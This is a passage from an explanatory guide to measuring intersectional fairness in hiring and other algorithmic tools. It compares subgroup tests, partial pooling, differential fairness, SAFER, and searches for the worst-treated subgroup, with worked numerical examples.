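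Two recent evaluations made more progress by choosing a context themselves. *ABLEIST*, the 2025 audit mentioned earlier, chose hiring as the use and disability as the starting axis, then added gender and caste.

Rahul and colleagues chose to study India, which gave them a reason to include caste, which a list borrowed from American law would leave out. They missed most interactions involving caste in their broad sweep, but found them in nearly every model once they relabelled individual personas. That kind of comparison is possible only with invented people.

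Neither evaluation provides much evidence about how the same models would treat a student or a patient. A developer could extend the approach by choosing several common uses, listing the axes for each, and reporting the results separately. A company that later builds a hiring tool on the model could test for that specific use.

### Systems of oppression instead of lists of attributes

Some critics think the analysis shouldn't start with subgroups. Kong sees intersectionality as mainly about how systems such as racism and sexism work together, and only secondarily about people's combinations of attributes. An analyst who keeps splitting the data into smaller groups may measure a disparity precisely without learning what causes it.

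Kong illustrates this with the face-analysis systems that made most of their errors on Black women. The immediate cause may be that the training data contained few photographs of them. But the people who chose those photographs were often poorly paid online workers who risked losing access to the work if they ignored instructions. Engineering teams with few Black women then failed to notice the gap. Equalising the error rates would leave these conditions unchanged, and she calls it a "band-aid solution".

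Kong also denies that equal rates are always fair. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a philosophy graduate programme, and an algorithm admits 10 white men and 1 Black woman, a third of each group. She argues that in a field with so few Black women, a fair algorithm might need to admit two or all three of them. Many people would reject this, and since the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023, a US university that tried it would probably break the law. The example still shows that a parity metric doesn't account for how the pool of applicants came about.

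In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) reviewed 30 papers on AI fairness and intersectionality to see how far researchers had taken up the structural view. They checked each paper against six themes from the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge. Almost all the papers (97%) engaged with complexity, though often only by handling many subgroups. Only 53% engaged with power, even though addressing one of several questions on a theme was enough to count. Most of the papers reduced intersectionality to improving fairness metrics across subgroups.

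Of the papers that cited the literature on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of those that didn't. But only eight papers didn't cite it, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The review is good evidence that many researchers use the word "intersectionality" narrowly. It doesn't test whether a structural analysis finds more harms or leads to fairer systems.

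Ovalle and colleagues don't reject subgroup metrics, and neither they nor Kong offer a single method. Between them, they would have an analyst do several things that a table of selection rates doesn't require:

- trace who collected and labelled the data, and under what conditions
- ask who decided what the system should optimise
- learn from affected communities how a system can harm them even after it passes a legal audit
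- write down the social assumptions behind each statistical step, and revisit them as the project develops
- ask whether the system should serve a different purpose, such as helping people after prison instead of predicting who will reoffend

In Kong's hiring example, the second of these would point to the definition of success. The tool counts a promotion as success, so it treats the managers' past failure to promote Asian women as a fact about Asian women. Equalising selection rates by race and gender would correct the result for the subgroups on the list. Replacing promotion with a better measure of job performance could also help the West Coast graduates and anyone else managers had unfairly passed over, without the analyst having to name them.

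That is an advantage over adding more subgroups, but the structural view doesn't stop the regress by itself. Gasdaglis and Madva's version of the argument applies to oppression as well as to identity, since racism affects rich and poor Black women differently. An analyst still has to decide which systems of oppression to investigate. The analyst also can't tell whether a new definition of success has helped Asian women without comparing their selection rate with other people's.

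## How to estimate fairness for subgroups that remain small

Even a short list of comparisons can include subgroups too small for a reliable estimate. The employer's plan for 10,000 applicants has only 12 formal tests, yet it would usually miss a halved selection rate among 100 Native American applicants, and it doesn't test the racial group of 30 at all. Better statistical methods can help, but they replace the missing information about a small subgroup with an assumption, so an analyst needs to know what each method assumes.

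### Two tests with opposite presumptions

Himmelreich and colleagues propose that an auditor set a minimum standard, *c*, that a model must meet for every group. Their example is accuracy, the share of people for whom the model predicts correctly. Until the data show otherwise, their optimist's test presumes that the model meets the standard for every group, and their pessimist's test presumes that it falls short for at least one.

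If *m* is the observed accuracy in a group of *n* people, the optimist declares the model unfair when, for at least one group,

*m* + 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*) < *c*.

The pessimist declares it fair only when, for every group,

*m* − 1.64 × √(*m*(1 − *m*)/*n*) > *c*.

The factor 1.64 gives each group's test an error rate of about 5%. For a group in which the model is right 90% of the time, the left-hand sides are:

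| People in the group | Pessimist's bound | Optimist's bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79.0% | 101.0% |
| 1,000 | 88.4% | 91.6% |

The impossible 101% comes from the Wald formula. The Wilson bounds for the 20 people are 73.9% and 96.6%. An upper bound below 100% makes more sense, since a perfectly accurate model could not have made two mistakes.

The two tests nearly agree for a subgroup of 1,000 people, but for a subgroup of 20 the result depends largely on the presumption. If the standard is 80% accuracy, a model that is truly 90% accurate for the subgroup of 20 passes the pessimist's test only 39% of the time, because passing requires at least 19 correct predictions. A model that is truly 70% accurate fails the optimist's test only 23% of the time, because failing requires at least 8 errors. Himmelreich and colleagues suggest the pessimist's test where a model's mistakes could do serious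 harm.

The optimist needs to correct for multiple tests, as warned earlier, because each extra group adds a chance of a false alarm. The pessimist doesn't, because a model that falls short for one group can pass overall only if that group passes by luck, which happens about 5% of the time however many other groups there are. But a long list of groups makes the pessimist's test very hard to pass. With five subgroups of 20, a model that is 90% accurate for everybody would pass less than 1% of the time.

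Either test can also produce a score, which is the highest standard the model would pass. On the Adult census data, 4,256 white men in their fifties determined the optimist's score of 81%. Ten men in their sixties, in the race category "Other", determined the pessimist's score of 69%.

Both tests check whether every group meets a minimum standard, not whether groups do equally well. Given a large enough sample, a model that is right about 99% of white men and 85% of Black women passes at a standard of 80%. This makes the tests a poor fit for discrimination law. They are also a poor fit for selection rates, because whether one group's rate is high enough depends on the rates of the other groups.

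### Three requirements for a fairness metric

Himmelreich and colleagues derive their tests from three requirements, which they call desiderata:

- *Minimal justice.* The standard of fairness must not be lower for some groups, such as those that have faced discrimination. They think the size-weighted definition of Kearns and colleagues may violate this.
- *Consistent conceptualization.* The formula must apply the same idea of fairness to everyone. Molina and Loiseau's definition tolerates severe discrimination as long as it affects few enough people, so it fails.
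- *Incentive compatibility.* The metric must not reward anyone for collecting less data or for making predictions they know are wrong. Statistical parity fails on the second count, because a firm can equalise selection rates by turning away people it knows to be qualified.

They say that both of their tests satisfy minimal justice, since *c* is the same for every group. That judges the optimist's test too favorably, because it needs a larger shortfall to flag a smaller group. At a standard of 80%, it flags a group of 1,000 once observed accuracy falls to about 78%, but a group of 20 only at 60% or below.

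They concede that the optimist's test could discourage data collection, because a model can keep its good score as long as nobody gathers enough data to challenge it. To check this, they took 20 benchmark datasets and dropped two on which their models were 100% accurate. For each of the other 18, they found the subgroup that determined the score, then retrained the model with 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of that subgroup's members. The optimist's score, the pessimist's score and accuracy all tended to rise as the data grew. They conclude that the optimist's test did not discourage data collection on these datasets.

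The experiment is relevant to a developer, whose model may improve with more training data, but not to an employer testing a finished tool. If the tool's accuracy stays at 90%, testing it on 1,000 people instead of 20 lowers the optimist's bound from 100% to 91.6% and raises the pessimist's from 79.0% to 88.4%. The employer therefore has a reason to stop at 20 people under the optimist's test, but to continue under the pessimist's. The researchers also measured accuracy partly on people whose data the models had trained on, so memorisation may explain some of the improvement.

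### Partial pooling

Both tests use only a subgroup's own data. An analyst can often estimate its rate more accurately by also using data on other people who share one of its traits. For Native American women, those are other women and other Native Americans.

Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the subgroup's observed rate and the rate that its axes predict, using the additive prediction described earlier. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, give the weight as

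*w* = true variance / (true variance + sampling variance),

and the estimate is then *w* × observed rate + (1 − *w*) × predicted rate. The true variance measures how far subgroups' real rates typically lie from their predictions. The sampling variance measures the noise in this subgroup's observed rate, and shrinks as the subgroup grows.

Suppose the hiring tool selects 5 of 50 Native American women (10%), but the rate predicted from their sex and race is 20%, and subgroups' real rates have a standard deviation of 4 points around their predictions. The variance of the real rates around their predictions is 0.04² = 0.0016, and the sampling variance is 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0032. The observed rate therefore gets a weight of one-third and the prediction gets two-thirds, so the pooled estimate is 16.7%.

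With these numbers, pooling is the same as adding 100 imaginary applicants, 20 of them selected. The effect depends heavily on the size of the subgroup:

| People in the subgroup | Observed rate | Weight on the observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 19.1% |
| 50 | 10% | 33% | 16.7% |
| 100 | 10% | 50% | 15.0% |
| 900 | 10% | 90% | 11.0% |

If the assumptions hold, the typical error for subgroups of 50 falls from 5.7 points to 3.3. The analyst can estimate the 4-point figure, rather than guess it, by applying the variance correction described earlier to the gaps between observed and predicted rates.

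### When pooling hides the harm

Pooling works well when harms are additive. If the tool penalises women and Native Americans separately, the predicted rate for Native American women includes both penalties, so the analyst can estimate the combined effect even for a subgroup of two people.

Pooling works less well when a harm is specific to the combination, because the prediction leaves out such harms by design. If the real rate for the 50 Native American women is 10%, the pooled estimate will average 16.7%, with a typical error of 6.8 points, compared with 4.2 for the observed rate. Against a subgroup selected at 20%, the pooled estimate gives an impact ratio of 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the observed rate gives 0.5, which fails it.

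Pooling can hide a harm even more easily when it affects only one subgroup. Suppose that 55 of 56 subgroups match their predictions exactly and one is 10 points below. The standard deviation of these differences is only 1.3 points, so if the harmed subgroup has 50 people, its own data get a weight of about 5%. If its predicted rate is 20% and its observed rate is 10%, the pooled estimate is 19.5%. Pooling assumes that departures from the prediction follow a bell curve, and a single large departure among many zeros doesn't fit one.

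Some methods pull estimates toward the overall average instead of the axes' prediction. Those can hide additive harm as well.

An analyst should publish each subgroup's observed rate and size beside its pooled estimate. If the analyst has a specific hypothesis that a subgroup is treated unfairly, a reassuring pooled estimate isn't evidence against it.

### MAIHDA in health research

Health researchers often pool information across subgroups using multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy (MAIHDA). "Discriminatory accuracy" means how well a person's subgroup predicts the outcome, not whether anyone discriminated. MAIHDA treats people as nested within subgroups, much as education researchers treat pupils as nested within schools.

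The analyst fits two models. The first contains no axes and estimates how much of the variation between people lies between subgroups. The second adds the axes as separate effects, leaving each subgroup with a remainder that the axes don't explain. If most of the variation between subgroups disappears in the second model, the inequality is mainly additive.

Evans and colleagues demonstrate this on simulated blood-sugar data for 33,000 people in 384 subgroups, defined by sex, race or ethnicity, education, income and age. The second model needs 13 coefficients, while an ordinary regression with every interaction would need 384. Subgroup averages range from 23.5 to 53.8 in the observed data and from 34.2 to 48.1 after pooling in the first model. The range narrows because the most extreme averages tended to come from small subgroups.

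They advise checking whether the smallest subgroups all belong to one minority. If so, the model will pull that minority's estimates toward the prediction more than everyone else's. In the hiring data, this would happen to Native American applicants. This is hard to reconcile with minimal justice, because the same observed rate of 10% would affect the estimate much less in a small subgroup than in a large one.

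Simulation studies have found accurate estimates with an average of about 10 people per subgroup, but Evans and colleagues caution that nobody has thoroughly tested how far this generalises. Estimates that are accurate on average can still be poor for an unusual subgroup.

MAIHDA seems less sensitive to the number of subgroups than the largest gap is. *Methodological insights into multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy* (Humbert, 2024) used a survey of over 42,000 people about gender-based violence in European research organisations, and found no significant relationship between the number of subgroups defined and the share of variance that lay between subgroups. Researchers still disagree about what MAIHDA results show about intersectional disadvantage. *Understanding unequal ageing* describes a recent exchange in which Lizotte and colleagues dispute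 the usual interpretation and Evans and colleagues defend it.

### Structured regression

*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a version of pooling for testing AI systems. Its sample of 5,000 hospital patients with diabetes included 620 women aged 80 or over, but only 6 of them were Hispanic. Dividing the patients by race, age and gender produced 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people.

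Their regression has a term for each category on each axis and another for each of the 32 subgroups. It can also include explanatory factors, such as how often patients had been in hospital. A penalty on large coefficients sets many of them to zero. With no penalty, the method returns each subgroup's observed rate, and with a very large one it gives every subgroup the same rate. The researchers choose the size of the penalty by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the data and checking its predictions on the rest.

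The estimates were much more accurate than observed rates, especially for subgroups of 25 or fewer. Two older and simpler pooling methods, James-Stein and empirical Bayes, did about as well. The regression's main advantages are that it can include explanatory factors and comes with confidence intervals. These intervals were up to 20% narrower than standard ones and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

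Herlihy and colleagues also found a simple improvement for analysts who don't want to pool the rates at all. They averaged the noise across subgroups and divided by each subgroup's size, instead of estimating the noise separately in each subgroup. Intervals built this way had close to the right coverage, while intervals from separate estimates were too narrow. Averaging also prevents the zero-width intervals that arise when everyone in a tiny subgroup has the same outcome.

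To look for harm specific to a combination of attributes, they test whether adding interaction terms makes the regression fit better. They applied this test to five commercial speech-recognition systems, using 4,282 audio clips of Black and white men and women. When they treated every clip as independent, they found an interaction between race and gender. But the clips came from only 105 speakers, and when they averaged each speaker's clips first, separate effects of race and gender were enough to explain the errors. They add that an interaction could still exist, since 105 speakers may be too few to detect it.

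The test can also err in the other direction. In one synthetic dataset, the researchers made the outcome depend only on the average number of diagnoses in each subgroup. The test still reported a strong interaction between age and race, even after adjusting for diagnoses.

### Differential fairness

Pooling changes the estimates that go into a fairness metric. Differential fairness, which Foulds and colleagues introduced, is a metric made for intersectional subgroups. It requires that for every outcome *y* and every pair of subgroups *s* and *t*,

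e^(−ε) ≤ P(*y* given *s*) / P(*y* given *t*) ≤ e^ε.

The smallest ε that satisfies this is the natural logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' rates. An ε of 0 means all subgroups have equal rates. In the opening hiring table, the largest ratio is 60% to 35%, so ε is ln(60/35), or 0.54. The four-fifths rule corresponds to ε = −ln(0.8), or 0.22.

The metric also covers unfavourable outcomes, which can matter more than the selection rates. In an example from Foulds and colleagues, a university admits 81 of 87 applicants from one subgroup and 55 of 80 from another. The admission rates are 93.1% and 68.8%, a ratio of 0.74. The rejection rates are 6.9% and 31.3%, so one subgroup is 4.5 times as likely to be rejected, and ε is 1.51. For gender alone ε is 0.23, and for race alone it is 0.87. The ε for broader groups can never exceed the ε for the full combinations.

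That guarantee makes differential fairness attractive when there are many axes, but small counts make ε unstable. The value of 1.51 depends on only six rejections in the first subgroup. With three rejections, ε would be 2.20, and with none it would be infinite. Because ε depends on the most extreme pair of subgroups, chance also tends to push it up as the number of subgroups grows.

Foulds and colleagues suggest smoothing the counts by adding a small number, α, to each outcome in each subgroup. This removes the infinities, but the result then depends on α as well as on the actual outcomes. Suppose the tool selects neither of two disabled Native American women and 20% of every other, much larger subgroup. With α = 1, the women's smoothed selection rate is 25%, so they appear to do better than everyone else, and ε is 0.22. With α = 0.1, their rate is 4.5% and ε is 1.48. With α = 0.01, their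 rate is 0.5% and ε is 3.70.

### A Bayesian estimate of the same metric

*Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) replaces this arbitrary smoothing with a form of partial pooling. A logistic regression predicts each subgroup's odds of the outcome from its value on each axis. The model then moves each prediction toward the subgroup's observed rate, and moves it further when the subgroup has more data. Software draws many sets of rates that are plausible given the data, and the analyst can compute ε for each set and report a range.

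To test the model, they estimated ε from 1% of the Adult data and compared it with the value from all the data. Estimates from raw counts were off by 2.1 on average, which means the ratio was wrong by a factor of about eight. Estimates from smoothed counts were off by 0.74. The new model's estimates were off by 0.34, which means the ratio was wrong by a factor of 1.4.

On 1% of COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants and reoffending, the new model's error was 0.39. A simpler Bayesian regression had an error of only 0.21, even though it leaves out interactions between attributes. A low average error is therefore not evidence that a model can detect a harm specific to one combination of attributes. The researchers also merged Native Americans with other small categories in both datasets, so the results don't show how well the method works for the smallest subgroups.

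Himmelreich and colleagues object that these models don't allow the same kind of statistical and ethical analysis as a confidence interval. But Bayesian models also produce an interval for each subgroup, and an auditor could use the ends of that interval in the optimist's or pessimist's test. The auditor would then have to disclose that some of the evidence behind the interval comes from other subgroups.

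### SAFER

Noise is also a problem during training, because many fairness methods penalise a model for every gap in the training data, including gaps that arise only by chance. SAFER, the training method proposed in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, concentrates the penalty on gaps that are distinguishable from noise.

The paper first defines a score called significant excess, which is the distance from zero to the nearest end of a gap's confidence interval. If a subgroup is 15 points behind with an interval from 5 to 25, its excess is 5 points. An interval from −2 to 32 includes zero, so the excess is zero. The overall score is the average across subgroups.

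During training, SAFER measures the strength of the evidence for each gap and barely penalizes gaps that aren't significant at the usual 5% level. It uses a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the data fit with and without a gap. The Wald test would be a poor choice because a model could satisfy it by making its estimates noisier instead of fairer. SAFER also adds a small penalty to all gaps, so those that aren't significant still have some effect on training.

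The researchers compared methods on five datasets, looking at gaps in the true positive rate. Each method had to at least halve the significant excess of an ordinary model. The table shows the lowest log loss at which SAFER and its closest rival, a penalty on all gaps, met this requirement. Log loss measures prediction error, so lower is better. A model that gives everyone a 50% chance scores 0.693.

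| Dataset | SAFER | Penalty on all gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.383 | 0.411 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.625 | 0.634 |
| German Credit | 0.535 | 0.536 |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| ACS (public health coverage) | 0.520 | 0.522 |

SAFER did best on all five datasets, though the difference on German Credit is smaller than the uncertainty. The comparison also favours SAFER, because each method had to halve the score that SAFER is designed to reduce.

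A separate experiment on German Credit gives stronger evidence for using the significance threshold. The training set had 500 people and about 32 subgroups, and the ordinary model had almost no statistically significant gaps. When the researchers removed the threshold and increased the penalty, log loss rose from about 0.53 to 0.69, which is about what guessing would give. With the threshold, it stayed near 0.53. On COMPAS, where many gaps were statistically significant, removing the threshold made no difference.

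The test often misses real gaps in small subgroups. In simulated data with a true gap of 15 points, it detected the gap in about 9% of runs when the subgroup had 5 people who should have received the favourable outcome, and in about 95% when it had 120. When the test misses the gap, SAFER would do little about a serious disparity. The paper recommends treating such small subgroups as unresolved and reporting their raw gaps.

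A vendor could also lower an audit score based on significant excess by adding tiny subgroups to the list, because a subgroup with no established gap counts as zero in the average. If one of ten subgroups has an excess of 5 points and the others have none, the average is 0.5. Adding ten subgroups of two people each would probably cut that to 0.25 without any change in the tool.

### When to look for more people or interview them

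A better estimator is the right choice when the data are fixed, the list of subgroups is long and the analyst expects mostly additive harm. If the harm is specific to a combination of attributes, collecting more data on that subgroup helps much more than a better estimator. In the pooling example, the subgroup's observed rate gets a weight of 33% with 50 people and 80% with 400.

Random sampling is an inefficient way to reach 400, so the analyst can oversample, which means recruiting a small subgroup at more than its share of the population. A random panel of 2,000 people taking the employer's timed test would include about 10 Native American women. If their selection rate were 20%, the estimate of that rate would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Recruiting 300 would cut the error to 2.3 points. However, paid volunteers may differ from real applicants. The analyst also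 has to weight the subgroups back to their true shares before calculating any overall rate.

Machine-learning engineers also use "oversampling" to mean copying existing records to balance a training set. Copying two people's records 100 times can change how a model trains, but an audit still has evidence from only two people.

Oversampling has to be planned before the data are collected. Evans and colleagues note that unless a survey deliberately includes extra transgender or non-binary people, many subgroups of these people will be small or empty, and no model can recover much about them afterwards. Privacy also limits data collection, because someone in a subgroup of two is easy to identify. Himmelreich and colleagues say explicitly that their tests don't imply that anyone should collect more data.

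Interviews are most useful when few people belong to the subgroup, or when nobody knows how the harm happens. If a blind applicant shows that an employer's timed test doesn't work with a screen reader, the employer can fix it without estimating a selection rate. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* similarly recommends examining the decision procedure, the information it uses and the organisation's documented practices when a subgroup is too small for a statistical test. Interviews can't show how common a problem is, and rejected applicants may not know what went wrong, so the employer should also try the timed test under the same conditions.

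## How to check what the chosen groups leave out

Pooling, oversampling and interviews help only with subgroups that someone has already listed, not with subgroups nobody thought of or axes that were dropped before the analysis began. Reviewers can often tell from the list that something is missing, and software can then search the data for subgroups that were left off.

### Signs of a bad list

| What went wrong | Sign in the published analysis |
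|---|---|
| The analyst chose axes because labels existed | Every axis matches a column in the data, and no axis appears as untested |
| The analyst used US categories in another country | The categories match a US form, and local minorities fall under "white" or "other" |
| The analyst merged groups until a gap vanished | A combined category has no separate figures and no stated reason |
| The analyst settled the list after seeing results | There is no dated plan, or a cutoff such as age 47 has no legal or practical basis |

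None of these signs proves bad faith, and the first is very common. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) note in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* that researchers who try to correct bias often pick subgroups for which they happen to have annotations. In medical work, these are usually men and women, "white" and "non-white", and a few broad age bands.

Categories borrowed from another context can hide the people an audit most needs to find. Himmelreich and colleagues mention that Hungarian Roma face discrimination in housing and that French people of Maghrebi (North African) descent face it at work. US federal forms long counted North Africans as white, so if an audit of a French hiring tool used the categories from those forms, it would put Maghrebi applicants in the same group as the majority.

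Merging groups can do similar damage unintentionally. Alloula and colleagues cite a 2023 study of clinical risk models in which performance often varied more within four standard ethnic groups than between them.

Critics can also choose the groups after seeing a model's results. Kearns and colleagues give the extreme case, in which someone defines a group as everyone the model misclassified, so any imperfect model is unfair to that group.

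### A search for the worst subgroup

With ten binary axes there are 59,048 groups and subgroups, too many to go through by hand. Kearns and colleagues designed an auditor, meaning an algorithm that searches for the subgroup with the largest violation. They measure the violation as

share of people in the subgroup × |subgroup's selection rate − overall selection rate|.

A system passes if this product is no more than a tolerance, γ, for every subgroup in a chosen class. Otherwise, the auditor returns a subgroup whose product exceeds γ. For the gerrymandered classifier, the product is zero for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, but 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 for Black women.

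The auditor trains a simple model to predict the tool's decisions from people's protected traits alone, rather than listing the subgroups one by one. If the model beats a constant guess, its rule describes people the tool treats differently. If no simple rule predicts the decisions, no subgroup that such a rule can describe can have a large fairness violation. An outsider can run this search without seeing the tool's other inputs.

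Kearns and colleagues prove that finding the worst subgroup is as hard as a learning problem with no known fast solution in the worst case. Ordinary learning methods often solve such problems in practice, but an audit that uses them can still miss the worst subgroup.

They also used the auditor during training. One algorithm fitted a classifier, and the auditor repeatedly identified the subgroup it treated worst. The task was to predict which of 1,994 US communities had high crime rates, and subgroups could combine 18 mostly race-related measures. The resulting classifiers ranged from 12% error with a violation of 0.025 to 21% error with no violation, compared with 30% error for always predicting low crime. These figures were measured on the training data, so they don't show how fair the classifiers would be in other communities.

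### Why the subgroups have to be simple

A search over every possible set of people would always find the set of misclassified people. Kearns and colleagues avoid this by allowing only subgroups that a simple rule can describe, such as "women aged 40 and over with a disability".

VC dimension measures the simplicity of a class of rules as the largest number of people the class can split in every possible way. The lower it is, the less likely a rule is to fit chance patterns in the data. For combinations of *d* yes-or-no traits, the sample needed for a given precision grows in proportion to *d*. Going from 10 traits to 20 multiplies the number of full combinations by 1,024 but only doubles the data needed.

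This is consistent with the earlier result that auditing the largest gap takes a sample at least proportional to the number of groups, because Kearns and colleagues estimate the gap *multiplied by the subgroup's share*. Two people out of 10,000 can add at most 0.0002 to that product, however the tool treats them, so the estimate is precise even though their true selection rate is unknown.

### The objection to weighting by size

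Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weighting lowers the standard of fairness for small groups. Suppose a model is right about 85% of people overall but only 15% of one group, a gap of 0.7, and the tolerance for the weighted gap is 0.01. If the group makes up 1% of the data, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007, and the model passes. If it makes up 20%, the weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 (misprinted as 0.014 in their preprint), and the model fails badly.

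(The second case is slightly impossible, since a model that fails 85% of a fifth of the population can't be right more than 83% of the time overall. The largest possible weighted gap is 0.136, which makes the same point.)

The example also shows that the measure gives developers a bad incentive. Collecting more data on the neglected group can turn a pass into a fail, even if the model treats the group's members the same way as before. Himmelreich and colleagues tested this on real data and found that the measure seems to discourage data collection.

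The hiring tool in the running example selects 20% of applicants, so a subgroup's shortfall can be at most 20 points. With a tolerance of 0.01, the tool could reject every member of any subgroup of up to 500 people (5% of applicants) and still pass.

Kearns and colleagues are right to say that statistical estimation requires some allowance for small groups, but their weighting allows more than is necessary. If a group is 100 times smaller, the noise in its selection rate is only 10 times larger, but its weight is 100 times smaller. If the tool rejected all 100 Native American applicants, the weighted gap would be 0.002. Women, who are half the applicants, would have the same weighted gap if their selection rate were 0.4 percentage points below the overall rate. Chance alone would produce a difference at least that large for women about one time in three, but would lead to the rejection of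 all 100 Native American applicants less than once in a billion tries.

The weighting can also lead the search to choose a broader group over an intersection. In the opening hiring table, Black women are 12.5 points below the overall rate and women as a whole are 7.5 points below it. But Black women are a quarter of the applicants and women are half, so multiplying each gap by the group's share gives 0.031 for Black women and 0.038 for women, and the auditor would report a sex gap.

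Gohar and Cheng add that methods that limit the subgroups for efficiency risk repeating fairness gerrymandering. This is the same objection as Kong's charge of arbitrariness. Analysts using this auditor should therefore treat it as a search for large-scale problems and examine small subgroups separately, ranking them by the strength of the evidence.

### Accurate scores in every subgroup

Many tools produce a score and leave the decision to someone else. A score is calibrated if it matches what happens, so that 60% of the people who score 60% succeed. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017), Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within every subgroup that a simple rule can pick out.

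Suppose a hiring tool gives each of 1,000 applicants a 60% chance of succeeding in the job, and 600 of them would succeed, so the score looks accurate. Of the 100 Black women among them, 78 would succeed, compared with 522 of the other 900, or 58%. The tool underrates these Black women by 18 percentage points, which can't be seen by checking all the applicants together.

Gohar and Cheng write the requirement as

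|E[*c*(*x*) · (*y* − *v*) given a score of *v*]| ≤ α for every subgroup and every score *v*,

where *c*(*x*) is 1 for members of the subgroup and 0 for everyone else, *y* is 1 for people who succeed, and α is the tolerance. In this form, the average runs over everyone with the score, not just members of the subgroup. The error for Black women therefore counts as 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018, and would pass at a tolerance of 0.02. So this version also favours large subgroups. The original paper likewise proves that multicalibration is achievable for any collection of *large* subgroups, by a predictor only slightly more complex than the rules that define them.

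A multicalibration algorithm starts with an existing model, finds a subgroup whose scores are off, corrects them and repeats. Multiaccuracy, a less demanding standard, requires only that the average error in each subgroup be small. A tool could still meet it while overrating a subgroup's weaker members and underrating its stronger ones, if the errors cancel out.

Multicalibration doesn't require equal selection rates, and it is only as good as the record of who succeeded. In Kong's hiring example, a perfectly multicalibrated tool would give Asian women low scores because it would accurately predict that managers rarely promote them. An employer also has no record of how rejected applicants would have done.

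### Exact search over millions of subgroups

*Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2025) compares two sets of people, such as those a tool selected and those it rejected. The Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy is the largest difference between any group or subgroup's share of one set and its share of the other. In the opening hiring table, women are 42.1% of the people the firm hired and 57.1% of those it rejected, a difference of 15 percentage points.

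Mixed-integer optimisation, a technique for problems made up partly of yes-or-no choices, finds the maximum. Here the choices are whether to include each trait in the rule. The solver was set to ignore subgroups with fewer than ten people. It can rule out whole families of larger subgroups without checking each one, and when it finishes, it has proved that none in the data is worse than the one it found.

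Tests of the method used US census records from 2018, with samples of about 10,000 to 380,000 people. Some tests compared people with different outcomes, such as high and low earners in California, and others compared the populations of two states. The number of possible subgroups ranged from about 1,200 to more than 5 billion. The solver nearly always finished within ten minutes. Only 13 runs ran out of time, all on three large datasets with many traits.

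They also prove a limit on how far the true discrepancy can exceed the observed one. With *d* yes-or-no traits and *N* people in the smaller set, the excess is at most

4 × √((2*d* + ln(2/δ)) / 2*N*)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The required sample again grows only in proportion to *d*, but it starts out large. The hiring tool selected 2,000 people, so with ten traits and 95% confidence the margin is 31 percentage points, which is far too wide to certify anything. Getting it down to 5 points would take about 78,000 selected applicants. The formula covers the worst case, and in the census tests the estimates settled down with much smaller samples.

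*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues, 2026) proves that a subgroup's discrepancy between selected and rejected people equals its weighted gap divided by the product of the overall shares of people selected and rejected. Those shares are the same for every subgroup, so the same subgroup is worst on both measures. The objection to size weighting therefore also applies to Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy.

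The 2026 paper used five Californian census datasets with between 1,229 and 56,008,799 subgroups. On samples of 50,000 people, its solver found subgroups with notably larger violations than GerryFair, Kearns and colleagues' software, did, so GerryFair could certify a system as fair when a worse subgroup exists. This comparison used subgroups defined by a weighted sum of traits, which can be hard to describe in words. For plain combinations such as "Black women over 60", the solver could also prove that it had found the worst one.

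Němeček and colleagues then trained classifiers that had to keep every subgroup's violation below a threshold. They added a constraint only when the solver found a subgroup that exceeded the threshold, and never needed more than 47 constraints, even with millions of subgroups. Accuracy fell modestly. On people outside the training data, violations were slightly above the threshold, mostly by less than half.

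All of these searches can find a combination the analyst overlooked, but not an axis or category that nobody recorded.

### Confirming a find on fresh data

A search returns the most extreme of thousands of subgroups, so the gap it finds is probably larger than the true gap by chance. If the tool selects everyone at the same rate, the expected gap for that subgroup among next year's applicants is zero.

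When a search finds a subgroup with a large gap, the analyst should write down the rule that defines the subgroup and test the gap on people whose data the search didn't use. An ordinary significance test on the original data isn't enough, because the search chose the subgroup for its large gap in those data. The new test covers a single hypothesis, so it needs no correction for the thousands of subgroups in the search. The toolkit *humancompatible.detect* (2025) has separate functions for the two stages, one to find the worst subgroup and one to check a named subgroup against a tolerance.

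The fresh data can come from the next hiring round or from part of the sample that the analyst set aside at random. Setting aside half the sample leaves fewer people for both stages, which is most serious for small subgroups. Failing to confirm a gap in a small subgroup is weak evidence of fairness, so the employer may need to keep checking for several years.

### A real gap can still point to the wrong groups

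Alloula and colleagues show that retraining a system to do better on the affected group, once a gap is confirmed, can backfire. They started from a real case in which a chest X-ray model worked better for one sex, and rebalancing the data by sex didn't help. Later work found that the model used chest drains and ECG wires as signs of disease, and that men and women had them at different rates.

They recreated this pattern in four datasets of handwritten digits, chest X-rays, celebrity photographs and online comments. In the X-ray version, the model had to detect fluid around the lungs, and a pacemaker was the misleading shortcut. In training, the presence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis for 95% of one sex and 80% of the other. In the test data, it was unrelated to the diagnosis.

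They then trained 306 models, using four methods of correcting bias and up to 15 ways of dividing people into subgroups. Compared with no correction, some groupings raised AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks cases, by more than 10 points. Others lowered it by up to 4 points, except in one case, where it fell by 14. Correcting by the attribute that stood in for sex worsened overall performance in 10 of 16 experiments.

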